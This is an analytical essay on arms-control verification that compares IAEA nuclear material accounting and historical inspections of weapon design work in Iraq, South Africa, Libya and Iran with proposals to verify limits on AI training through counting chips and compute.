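# Algorithmic Advances and Nuclear Weapon Design Knowledge: What Arms Control Can Verify When the Decisive Input Is an Idea

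## What inspectors can count, and why an algorithm is not such a thing

Verification in arms control means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement. It is most developed for nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to make or acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that they keep this promise through a system of declarations, measurements and inspections called safeguards. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores to establish how much uranium and plutonium is there. They generally do not ask what a country's scientists know about building a bomb, for reasons that go back to the system's origins.

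Researchers now ask whether something similar could hold states and companies to limits on artificial intelligence, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a requirement for advance approval of large ones. AI progress depends partly on specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, as they can uranium. It also depends on better ways of using the chips, which are ideas that can pass between laboratories in an email or over lunch.

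### How an inventory becomes evidence

Safeguards begin with a declaration, a state's formal report of the nuclear material it holds. The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones small enough that the operator can measure whatever crosses the boundary. The operator also periodically measures the stock inside. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) defines the book inventory as the last measured stock plus increases minus decreases, and "material unaccounted for" as the book inventory minus the new measured stock.

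An invented plant that makes plutonium fuel might report the following for one period.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 100.0 |
| Receipts | + 40.0 |
| Shipments | − 38.0 |
| Book inventory (what should be there) | 102.0 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 101.4 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.6 |

Probably no one has taken the missing 600 grams. Scales err, and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA treats a figure like this as an estimate of how much might have been available for diversion, not in itself as a sign that anyone diverted it. The test is whether measurement error could explain the gap. For plutonium fabrication, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an expected uncertainty of 0.5 per cent when a plant closes its balance. Applied roughly to the 102 kg on the books, that is about half a kilogram, so a gap of 0.6 kg is unremarkable.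 A gap of 3 kg would be about six times the expected error, and the operator would have to explain it.

The method becomes less effective as plants get larger. With fifty times the stock, the same half per cent uncertainty is about 25 kg, and that much could go missing undetected. The uncertainty also varies by type of facility, from 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment to 25 per cent for separate waste stores. The IAEA therefore supplements accounting with containment and surveillance measures, such as seals and cameras. Material in countable items is easier to verify. Where a site holds only intact fuel assemblies, the records and the count should match exactly, and any difference points to a problem that needs investigating.

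Inspectors check the operator's figures by examining the records and taking their own measurements. They can also compare records between areas, because every shipment from one area is a receipt in another, and the receiver must report any difference between the shipper's weight and its own. A thief therefore has to falsify records in more than one place. All of this depends on the physical fact that a kilogram moved out of one building is no longer in it.

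Accurate records of declared sites reveal little about undeclared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that safeguards built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although in each case the weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Under the later, stronger agreements called Additional Protocols, inspectors follow up tips from national intelligence agencies and can visit suspect sites much more easily. Baker counts no known major failure of the strengthened system, though a failure that nobody discovered would not be in the record.

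### What goes into a better AI model

Writers on AI policy usually divide the inputs to a model into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the text, images or other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods for arranging the model internally, feeding it the data and correcting its errors.

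One small advance in method reduces wasted computation when training a language model. The model learns from text fed to it in slots of a fixed length. Many texts are shorter than the slot, and a simple program fills the remaining space with blanks, which the chips still process. If the texts fill half of their slots on average, half of the compute is wasted. A programmer who notices this can pack several short texts into each slot, keeping them separate, and get the same training for about half the arithmetic. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of about two, meaning that the same chips can now train two such models instead of one.

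Discussions of "controlling algorithms" often fail to distinguish the algorithm, the code and the weights. In that example, the algorithm is the idea of packing short texts into one slot. It can be stated in a sentence, which gives a competent engineer most of what is needed to implement it. The code is the program that carries out the idea, perhaps a few dozen lines, and two firms would write it quite differently. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces. They are the finished model, and anyone with a copy can run it without repeating the training. Someone who looked only at the weights would have little chance of telling whether the developer had packed the texts.

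Most advances are harder to find than this one, and researchers disagree about how fast they accumulate. These advances matter to any rule based on compute. Baker noted that regulators would ideally keep revising a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, because better methods may let risky training runs fall below it.

### Four conditions for a declaration that someone can check

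The plutonium balance worked because plutonium has four properties. Inspectors can locate it, they can count it in agreed units, moving it removes it from where it was, and a proper search of a place can show that none is there. Declaring an item with all four properties is useful because a false declaration leaves something for inspectors to find. The table compares plutonium with three things that matter in AI on each property.

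| | Can an inspector locate it? | Can an inspector count it? | Does moving it remove it from where it was? | Can an inspector show that it is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes | Yes, by weight | Yes | At a given site, yes; across a country, only with wide powers to search |
| AI chip | In a large data centre, yes; a few chips are easy to hide | Yes, by the unit | Yes | At a given site, yes; across a country, with more difficulty, as chips emit no radiation |
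| Weights file | Only on a machine that the inspector may search | Its size, yes; the number of copies, no | No | No |
| Training method | No | No | No | No |

Inspectors can account for chips nearly as well as for plutonium, and in one respect better. Chips are discrete items, like fuel assemblies, so a register of them should balance exactly. If a data centre received 10,000 and shipped out 200, 9,800 should be on the premises, including broken ones, and measurement error cannot explain a shortfall.

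*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, makes the case for starting with chips. The Board argued that compute is necessary for "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and that the amount they need has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes large clusters of machines in data centres. It is excludable because a government or an owner can withhold a chip, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. It can also be measured in operations per second, memory and the connections between machines. The Board added that the supply is concentrated, with TSMC making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

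Detectability and quantifiability correspond to the conditions about locating and counting. Excludability is close to the condition about moving, since a chip in one party's hands is not in another's. The brief has no counterpart to the condition about absence, which chips meet least well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board itself warned that smugglers could divert chips before installation at a secure site, and that a developer could rent capacity in another jurisdiction. A state might then train a forbidden model abroad while having no unexplained chip on its own territory.

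Another difference between chips and plutonium, not shown in the table, is that plutonium becomes part of the weapon, so any that has gone into a bomb is missing from the store. A chip is a tool that training does not use up, so after a forbidden training run the 9,800 chips are still in their racks and the register still balances. An inspector therefore has to establish what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

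The UN Scientific Advisory Board described a proposal under which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for that notice before granting access. Both would then have records of the training, much as a shipper and a receiver do for plutonium. The Board judged such reporting technically feasible, but it was far less sure that mechanisms inside the hardware could verify a chip's activity between rival states. Some experts estimated that a version could be in production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. The Board's case for verifying compute is therefore stronger for counting chips than for establishing what they have computed.

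Inspectors can keep track of chips by counting them, but this does not work for a weights file. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner's records still balance after a theft. However, a computer can reduce any file to a short fingerprint called a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed that inspectors use such fingerprints to confirm that approved software in a weapon system had not changed. Inspectors could use the same check to tell whether the weights on a given machine are the declared ones, but it would not reveal a second copy in another country.

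Even a hash cannot identify a training method, because the same method can be written as endlessly many programs, each with a different hash. Methods also have no natural unit for counting; packing short texts, for example, could count as one idea or two. A person who teaches a method to someone else still knows it as well as before. Inspectors also cannot distinguish an engineer who has never heard of a method from one who falsely denies having heard of it. Nuclear law does not provide for this kind of verification. The Additional Protocol widens what states must report and defines the research it covers as work on processes such as enrichment and reprocessing. The IAEA notes that this definition excludes theoretical and basic scientific research.

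### Two claims about verifying limits on AI

One could conclude from this that nobody can verify a limit on AI, because nobody can verify ideas. A weaker conclusion is that a regime can leave ideas alone and verify what they need to have any effect, chiefly chips and the large installations that house them.

Mittelsteadt supplied much of the material for the strong claim but did not accept it. He wrote about AI inside weapon systems such as drones, which is a different problem from the training of large models, but the obstacles he listed apply to both. Algorithms run without visible markers, competition gives their owners strong reasons to hide them, and those produced by machine learning are often too complex for an inspector to read. He conceded that verification would seem impossible if inspectors had to see all the code in a system. His answer, which is the weak claim applied to a drone,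 was that they could examine only the parts that matter to the rule, such as the part that releases a weapon, and treat everything else as a closed box that may well contain AI.

Verifying a limit on what AI systems can do does not require verifying everything their abilities depend on. A nuclear bomb depends on design knowledge as well as plutonium, yet inspectors count the plutonium. The strong claim that limits on AI abilities cannot be verified overlooks this. Its other premises are sound, or nearly so. AI abilities do depend on methods as well as chips, and methods fail every condition for a checkable declaration. But the usual definition of verification does not require counting either. In the wording that Mittelsteadt took from United Nations bodies, verification is the collection and analysis of information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. An inventory is one of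 several sources of such information.

Mittelsteadt borrowed a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who held that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. This is easier to meet than a demand for certainty, since a regime could miss any number of clever ideas as long as it detected their large-scale use in time. But timely detection is difficult because a method can spread in an afternoon, and a state that already has the chips would need no new building or shipment to benefit from it.

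Baker gives the weak claim some support. He looked only at training that uses specialised chips in industrial numbers, and concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. This conclusion depends on preparations, including ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. It also assumes that dangerous training will continue to need chips in such numbers, and the weak claim depends on that assumption. If better methods cut the chips needed for a dangerous training run from 20,000 to 200, inspectors could keep perfect records of every large data centre in the world and still miss it.

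## Why nuclear verification counted material and left bomb design aside

In 1945 and 1946, two small groups of Americans planned the first nuclear controls to prevent an arms race, and they too had to decide what to do about ideas. Both concluded that the American monopoly of the bomb could not last, and the later group added that inspectors alone could not prevent an arms race. They proposed to control uranium instead. Nuclear safeguards still rest on their reasoning, which holds only under conditions that AI chips may not meet.

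### Why secrecy would not last

In June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the US government a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Historians remember it mainly for its advice against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, but it also discussed whether the United States could protect itself by keeping its discoveries secret.

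The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for long. British scientists already knew the basic results, and French physicists had enough background to catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the main facts by 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, however well the Americans concealed it. Peace would make secrecy harder, because the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue related work. The report said other countries might need three or four years after a first demonstration of the bomb to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

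Franck and colleagues also doubted that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium ore, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. But countries could still agree to account for the ore, and the scientists sketched two ways to do this, neither of which controlled what physicists knew. An international board could station agents at the mines and ration the ore, so that no country received enough to make nuclear explosives in quantity. This would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while the board kept exact books on "the fate of each pound of uranium mined". This scheme needed more trust but left room for a nuclear industry. Modern material accounting works in much the same way.

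### Why inspectors could not do it alone

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to draw up a plan for international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and executives from chemical, electrical and telephone companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, began with the simplest scheme, in which every state promises not to build bombs and inspectors check. After seven weeks of study, the consultants concluded unanimously that this scheme offered no security.

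Their main reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb are the same process for much of the way. If states may do one but not the other, inspectors have to judge what a plant's owners intend. States that distrust one another's intentions have a motive to start secret programmes of their own.

The practical difficulties were also large. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank as well as check the accounts, and they would need to know where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. Companies would fear for their trade secrets. Capable people would not want the job, which the consultants compared to serving in the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the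 science, and could not sensibly look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous activity. It would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, operate the reactors that make plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence.

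Because only the Authority could mine uranium under this arrangement, an inspector could prove a violation just by finding any other mine, whatever its owner said it was for. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, the inspector would also have to follow the ore to see where it went. The consultants considered it far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to establish that a permitted one was breaking the rules.

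Bomb design was therefore on the list of dangerous activities. The consultants reserved it for the Authority, partly because a complete ban on studying atomic weapons would be hard to enforce and would leave the Authority ignorant of what was possible. They wanted all other research to be free, and wrote that any effort to confine human inquiry was doomed to fail. Yet they planned no systematic or large-scale inspection except for raw materials. The Authority would have to learn of secret weapon work at a national laboratory through its own scientists' contacts with their colleagues. If it had good grounds for suspicion, it might ask an international court to request access. The plan thus banned national work on bomb design but provided little means of detecting it. This mattered less as long as a design was useless without uranium.

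### Uranium, clay and iron

Barnard and colleagues knew that their plan depended on uranium being essential. If scientists might soon obtain atomic energy from "clay or iron or some other common material", they wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult. A high official had reportedly predicted that energy from clay was not far off. They replied that uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, another heavy metal, can serve as a source of explosive material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. They expected many discoveries in nuclear physics but thought it unlikely that any would change this.

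The consultants also estimated that revealing the secret American theoretical results might save a country with no bomb a year or so, or no significant time at all. Even with the complete theory, that country would need a major programme "surely lasting many years". The consultants wanted to persuade their own government to share information, which gave them a reason to keep the estimate of time saved low. But the difficulty of making the material did not depend on their estimate, since the plants that made it were among the largest industrial works of the war.

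The consultants argued that a bomb needs uranium, or material made with its help, which is a matter of physics. They also argued that turning uranium into explosive material takes a huge effort, but that depends on the methods available. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity. The consultants thought the effort would probably always be huge, but added that "it is not a law of nature", and they expected engineers to find cheaper and simpler processes. They therefore aimed for a system that would remain valid for the next decade or two. The Authority would do its own research and keep reconsidering where the line between safe and dangerous activities lay.

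### What the treaty took from the plan

The United States presented a revised plan to the United Nations later in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. The Authority was never created, and countries built their own reactors and enrichment plants. By the time they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, international ownership was no longer realistic. The treaty system is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected, with national nuclear industries constrained by promises and inspections, but it kept their idea of applying controls to the material.

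Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in UNODA's published text, forbids states that have nuclear weapons to hand them over, or to help a state without them "in any way" to manufacture or acquire them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to manufacture or acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in manufacturing them. These terms are broad, and would presumably cover a weapon designer's advice to a foreign bomb programme if he gave it on his government's behalf. But the treaty does not define "manufacture", and neither article mentions weapon design or weapon research.

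Article III, on verification, is narrower. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on "source or special fissionable material", meaning uranium, thorium, plutonium and the like. It also requires safeguards on exported nuclear material and on material that passes through specially designed equipment from abroad. Article IV, by contrast, gives every party a right to the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. Much of what a country learns in running a peaceful nuclear industry would also help it make material for a bomb.

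After the treaty entered into force in 1970, a committee of the IAEA's governing board worked out what each country's safeguards agreement should contain. The board then asked the agency's head to use the result, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 after its document number, as the basis for negotiations. Paragraph 28 defines the technical aim as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown", and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection.

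Each term in this aim concerns material. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, notes that diversion has its ordinary meaning here, the use of nuclear material for something other than the peaceful purpose to which the state had committed it. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the amount from which the making of one bomb cannot be excluded. This definition rests on an assumption about bomb design, namely how much material a bomb-maker would need, and experts dispute whether the assumption is still right. Because the aim also covers "purposes unknown", inspectors need only establish that material is missing and the state cannot account for it, without finding a weapon or a weapon design.

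Other paragraphs confine inspectors' work to the material. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can insist that inspectors read sensitive plant drawings on its own premises. The inspectors' technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for in each area, with a margin of error. A state may even withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as submarine propulsion. It must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn, but the arrangement must not involve any classified knowledge of the military activity.

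An older conception of safeguards covered more than material. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's founding statute, under which safeguards also cover "information" that the agency supplies or that states exchange under its supervision. Even where its duties extended to information, the IAEA looked first to its methods for counting material. It wrote in its *Bulletin* that it had to judge case by case whether its checks on material were enough to cover equipment, or items that a state had derived from technological information.

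The table compares what the treaty allows with what inspectors check under the standard agreement.

| Activity in a state without nuclear weapons | Does the treaty ban it? | Do inspectors check it under the standard agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a bomb | Yes | Only indirectly, by looking for missing material |
| Accepting foreign help with building one | Yes | No |
| Designing a bomb on paper | Not mentioned | No |
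| Enriching uranium for fuel | No | Yes |
| Mining uranium | No | No, though the state must report certain imports and exports |
| Using nuclear material in a submarine reactor | No | No, while the material is in that use |

Inspectors therefore spend most of their time on legal activities such as enrichment, because these could produce the material for a bomb. The row on mining shows how far the treaty system had moved from the 1946 plan, which would have focused nearly all inspection on raw materials. Full safeguards now begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

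The standard agreement also allows the IAEA's governing board to report a state to the UN Security Council without proving a violation, if the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no material. This rule works for material because a state that has diverted nothing can normally show where its material is. A state could not show in the same way that none of its physicists had ever worked out a bomb design, so under a similar rule for knowledge, every state could be reported at any time.

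### The Nth Country Experiment

While diplomats were negotiating the treaty, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much the difficulty of designing a bomb would hinder countries that wanted one. The United States was the first country to build a bomb and the Soviet Union the second, and officials wanted to know how hard it would be for the "Nth". In May 1964 the laboratory assigned two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear explosive. Pipkorn left, and Robert Selden replaced him the following year. All three had doctorates in physics and no experience with weapons.

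They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support from the laboratory. They were told to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", meaning that having a few of them would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. The project ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, but this is uncertain because the government kept the summary report secret until 2003 and then released it with heavy deletions.

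The result supports what Franck and colleagues wrote about secrecy in 1945, but it comes from only one team, working in unusually good conditions. The participants had an American scientific education, access to computers and nearly twenty years of published nuclear physics. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which Franck and colleagues had considered valuable information in itself. They neither built nor tested their design. A real programme would have had to make the parts, handle dangerous metals and find out whether the bomb worked, which requires practical skills that cannot be learned from a library.

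Above all, the team had no fissile material, and a country in the same position would still have needed an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium. For nuclear programmes after the first few, obtaining material has generally been a greater obstacle than basic design. Material accounting depends on bombs needing fissile material, however good the design, and on that material being hard to make. If both conditions hold, inspectors who watch the material cover every bomb programme, however skilled its designers are. An easier way to make the material in a small building would weaken the system, even though a bomb would still need the material.

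### How well counting has worked

Baker compared the records of three kinds of nuclear agreement. Non-proliferation treaties rely on IAEA safeguards. The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and other ready-to-use weapons, and each side checked the other with satellites and, under the later treaties, on-site inspections. Test bans rely on sensors that pick up the waves and airborne particles from an explosion, including those in an international network of about 300 stations. In all three cases, verifiers looked for objects or physical effects and did not measure what weapon designers knew.

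The strengthened safeguards have no known major failure, and Baker found the same for the strongest widely used versions of the other two systems. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violation under these systems, and the verifiers detected them all. This is a good record, but with so few attempts it is weak evidence of how the systems would perform against frequent or more skilful cheating.

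Iraq is the clearest case in which the earlier safeguards missed secret sites. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material, but it also ran a secret enrichment programme at undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered that programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In Baker's assessment, Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The inspectors who then went in under a Security Council mandate examined weapon design work, which ordinary safeguards had not covered.

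Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme because the system directed them to declared sites. Their failure does not show that counting material was the wrong approach, since the programme was largely an effort to make material, in large buildings and with imported equipment, which is the kind of activity a material-based system exists to find. States responded by widening the search. The IAEA later described its task as giving credible assurance about "the absence of undeclared material and activities" as well as about declared material.

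Iraq counts against the 1946 consultants' confidence that a full programme, from the mine to the bomb, should be impossible to hide. But they had assumed an Authority with the right to survey territory everywhere, which the IAEA did not have, so Iraq was a fair test of the system states had agreed to, not of the consultants' plan. Baker notes that its failure in Iraq drove states to strengthen that system. He also found that each of the strongest systems had replaced a weaker one.

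### Is compute indispensable in the same sense?

Training an AI model is arithmetic, so it always requires some compute. But every office has some compute, so a verification regime can work only if dangerous training requires so much compute, or such unusual chips, that a developer would struggle to hide it.

Inspectors can rely on a physical minimum for fissile material, because below a certain amount no chain reaction can sustain itself. Better design can reduce the amount a bomb needs, but not to zero. For AI, nobody has established a comparable minimum amount of compute for a given ability. The only known figure is the smallest amount anyone has used to achieve that ability so far, and a better method can lower it. The need for large amounts of compute is therefore more like the need in 1946 for plants as large as those at Oak Ridge than like the need for uranium.

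Ordinary chips might also be a substitute too common to control, as clay or iron would have been if bombs could be made from them. The processors in gaming computers can do the same kind of arithmetic as specialised AI chips, though more slowly and at greater cost for a large training run. Baker's favourable estimate of the cost of inspecting data centres assumes that developers cannot evade inspection by using these chips. The consultants of 1946 had an easier case, because uranium then had few commercial uses and a private stock of it would have been hard to explain. A company today could give many innocent explanations for owning 10,000 AI chips, most of them true.

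AI models are also easier to copy than bombs. A country that copies another's bomb still needs fissile material to build it, whereas a developer who has copied the weights of a finished model needs only enough compute to run it.

These differences make compute a weaker basis for verification than uranium, but not a useless one. The consultants wanted a system that would work for ten or twenty years, run by an organisation that could tell when it had stopped working, so uranium did not have to remain indispensable for ever. By that standard, dangerous training has to keep requiring large numbers of chips long enough for a regime to adjust its rules. Physicists in 1946 could say with good reason that nobody would make a bomb from clay the following year. Whether anyone can give a similar assurance about compute depends on how fast training methods improve, and on whether the improvements help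 a developer with few chips as much as one with many.

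## Cases in which inspectors did pursue weapon design work

Inspectors pursued weapon design work in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran banned parts of it by name. Writers on arms control often say that it never tried to verify what people knew about designing a bomb, which is true of ordinary safeguards but not of these inspections.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

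Iraq accepted inspection of its weapon work as a condition of the 1991 ceasefire. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, material for them, components, or "any research, development, support or manufacturing facilities" connected with them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of all these items. The IAEA would then inspect the sites and destroy or remove what it found. These terms went well beyond Iraq's safeguards agreement, because they covered weapon research that used no uranium. But Iraq had to declare objects and places, and the resolution set no separate rule for what its scientists knew.

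Iraq's first declaration left out Al Atheer, the site where it planned to develop and build weapons. Documents forced it to change its account, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 compilation of inspectors' findings by the Federation of American Scientists. In late September 1991 an inspection team found a large cache of programme papers. Iraqi officials seized most of them back for about six hours and, as Iraq later stated, removed everything the weapon design group had produced, but they missed some. The papers that the IAEA kept proved what Al Atheer was for, and Iraq admitted it on 21 October. According to the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*, Iraq held inspectors in a car park for three days because they refused to give up documents, then let them leave with the documents intact.

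Interviews produced less information. After a visit in November 1991, the IAEA described Iraq's answers about weapon work, including theoretical calculations, as vague and general. Inspectors kept interviewing Iraqi staff at their workplaces for years, but some staff were unavailable and others had moved to private firms.

More documents surfaced after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had controlled the programme, fled the country. Iraq gave the IAEA a 198-page progress report by the Al Atheer team, covering a period missing from the seized papers. The team had issued it on 10 September 1991, five months after the date when Iraq claimed to have abandoned the programme. Inspectors had been in the country for four months by then and had not known the report existed.

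By August 1998 the IAEA had made almost 1,500 monitoring inspections in four years. In *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), the agency reported no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or could still make material for one, but it was less sure about design. Iraq maintained that it had considered no design options beyond those in a report of July 1990, and that it had never set up experiments to test its calculations. The IAEA wanted documents showing what the designers had achieved, but Iraq had not supplied enough. The agency could not rule out hidden copies of weapon documents, and its monitoring was not guaranteed to detect "computer-based weaponisation studies", which Iraq could easily conceal or disguise.

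Given this uncertainty, the IAEA assumed in its monitoring plan that Iraq knew enough to make weapons from any suitable material it might obtain. Inspectors then looked for the other things a revived programme would need. They measured radiation in rivers and from the air. They also joined another UN body in visiting sites with equipment suited to weapon work, even where nothing suggested such work was going on.

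The UN Special Commission, which handled Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, also had a mandate that covered research. Its reports concentrated on balances of weapons, components and agents, and covered know-how in less depth. Even with exceptional powers, inspectors accounted most fully for physical items.

### South Africa's missing drawings

South Africa secretly built and dismantled six nuclear devices before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to check that it was over. The treaty had not bound South Africa while the programme ran, so the country had no legal duty to explain it. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer who was on the IAEA team, describes the visits that followed as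 voluntary.

Officials destroyed most of the design records before the team could ask for them. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), on 17 March de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March, the day before his speech.

The team worked from the records and parts that remained. Most members traced the enriched uranium through records of transfers between its producer and the company that built the weapons, and concluded that all of it had been returned. Others compared the construction log books with handwritten lists made during dismantling, and matched the identification numbers on surviving parts. The findings agreed with South Africa's account. But South Africa had excluded two subjects from the investigation: the foreign sources of its materials and information, and the missiles or aircraft that would have carried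 the weapons. The team therefore had no authority to trace the sources of the designers' outside help, although Kelley recalls that people sometimes broke the rule in private conversation.

Inspecting a weapon design can also spread knowledge of it. IAEA employees are not supposed to learn how to design a bomb through their work, so only someone with clearance from a state that already had nuclear weapons could examine the South African designs. Kelley was the only such employee, although a Russian contractor helped on one visit. Kelley reported his findings to the agency's head without the design details, so his colleagues had to rely on his judgement. He writes that some individuals from states without nuclear weapons tried aggressively to get design information during the visits.

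The team advised South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and parts that could reveal the design. It counted a part as destroyed if, among other tests, nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than they could redesign or rebuild it. Parts destroyed to that standard would no longer save anyone time or money, but people who could do the work again would still be able to. The team also recommended keeping the archive for three months, in case questions arose, and then destroying it. This protected the design from thieves but ruled out any later check on the team's conclusions.

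The IAEA later lost most of its records of the visits. Staff who looked for them in 2004 found almost nothing. Some papers turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley reconstructed much of the programme from personal knowledge, 27 years after he had seen it. An ammunition factory used in the programme's early years had no known connection to it by 1993, but Kelley judged that the factory still had the experienced staff, test equipment and computer codes to start a new programme quickly.

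### Libya's purchased design

Libya bought its weapon design while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Kelley, Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied it with drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device. Khan was a metallurgist who built Pakistan's enrichment programme and later ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad.

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its programme. It showed the design documents to the IAEA, and officials sealed them and flew them to the United States the next month. Libya told the agency that it had taken no steps to assess or use the designs. Consistent with this, inspectors identified no workshop for weapon components, but they could not check what Libyan engineers had read or remembered.

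The seal secured one set of papers. The IAEA later learned that members of Khan's network had stored weapon information electronically, and anyone with access could have copied it. Removing the documents from Tripoli therefore did not show how many other copies existed or who had them.

### What states must report about research

In 1997, after the failure in Iraq, the IAEA's governing board approved a model for the Additional Protocols, which made some reporting of research routine. A state with a protocol must describe, in general terms, any development work on the nuclear fuel cycle that its government funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material, and say where it takes place. For research outside government control, the state must make every reasonable effort to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of nuclear waste. It also reports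 its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. If inspectors have questions about a declaration, they can ask to visit the laboratory, look around and take samples.

A state should therefore declare a government laboratory's project to develop a new enrichment process, but it need not declare bomb simulations at the same laboratory, because weapon design is not a stage of the fuel cycle. The declaration covers a project's existence, location and general nature, and leaves out most of what the researchers have learned. Inspectors can check such a declaration because a project usually has premises, equipment and staff, while a theoretical idea, which the protocol exempts, may have none of these.

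### The dispute over Section T

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), explicitly banned weapon design activities. According to a summary by Brookings, a Washington research institute, Iran agreed in Section T not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The section also covered several kinds of specialised equipment for work with explosives, some of which Iran could use for other purposes if a joint commission of the parties approved. Albright (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, welcomed the section as closing a loophole in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

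In a 2015 report quoted by MEMRI, a Middle East research institute, the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, years before the ban on such modelling. Investigators can thus sometimes establish that such work took place, but here they did so years afterwards and with help from foreign intelligence. The IAEA also found that its information did not support Iran's explanation of the purpose of a building at Parchin, a military site, and that Iran's extensive activity there since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to conduct verification.

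In 2017 a dispute broke out over checking Section T, partly about the IAEA's authority. The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification* pointed out that Section T does not mention the IAEA or explain how to verify its commitments. Russia held that the agency had no authority under the section. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the agreement as a whole, a Security Council resolution and the IAEA's own board had all directed the agency to monitor Iran's nuclear commitments, which included Section T. Blanc had worked on carrying out the agreement as a US official, so he had a stake in its reputation, but his reading of the mandate is persuasive because a section does not need its own inspection clause if the agreement assigns inspection elsewhere.

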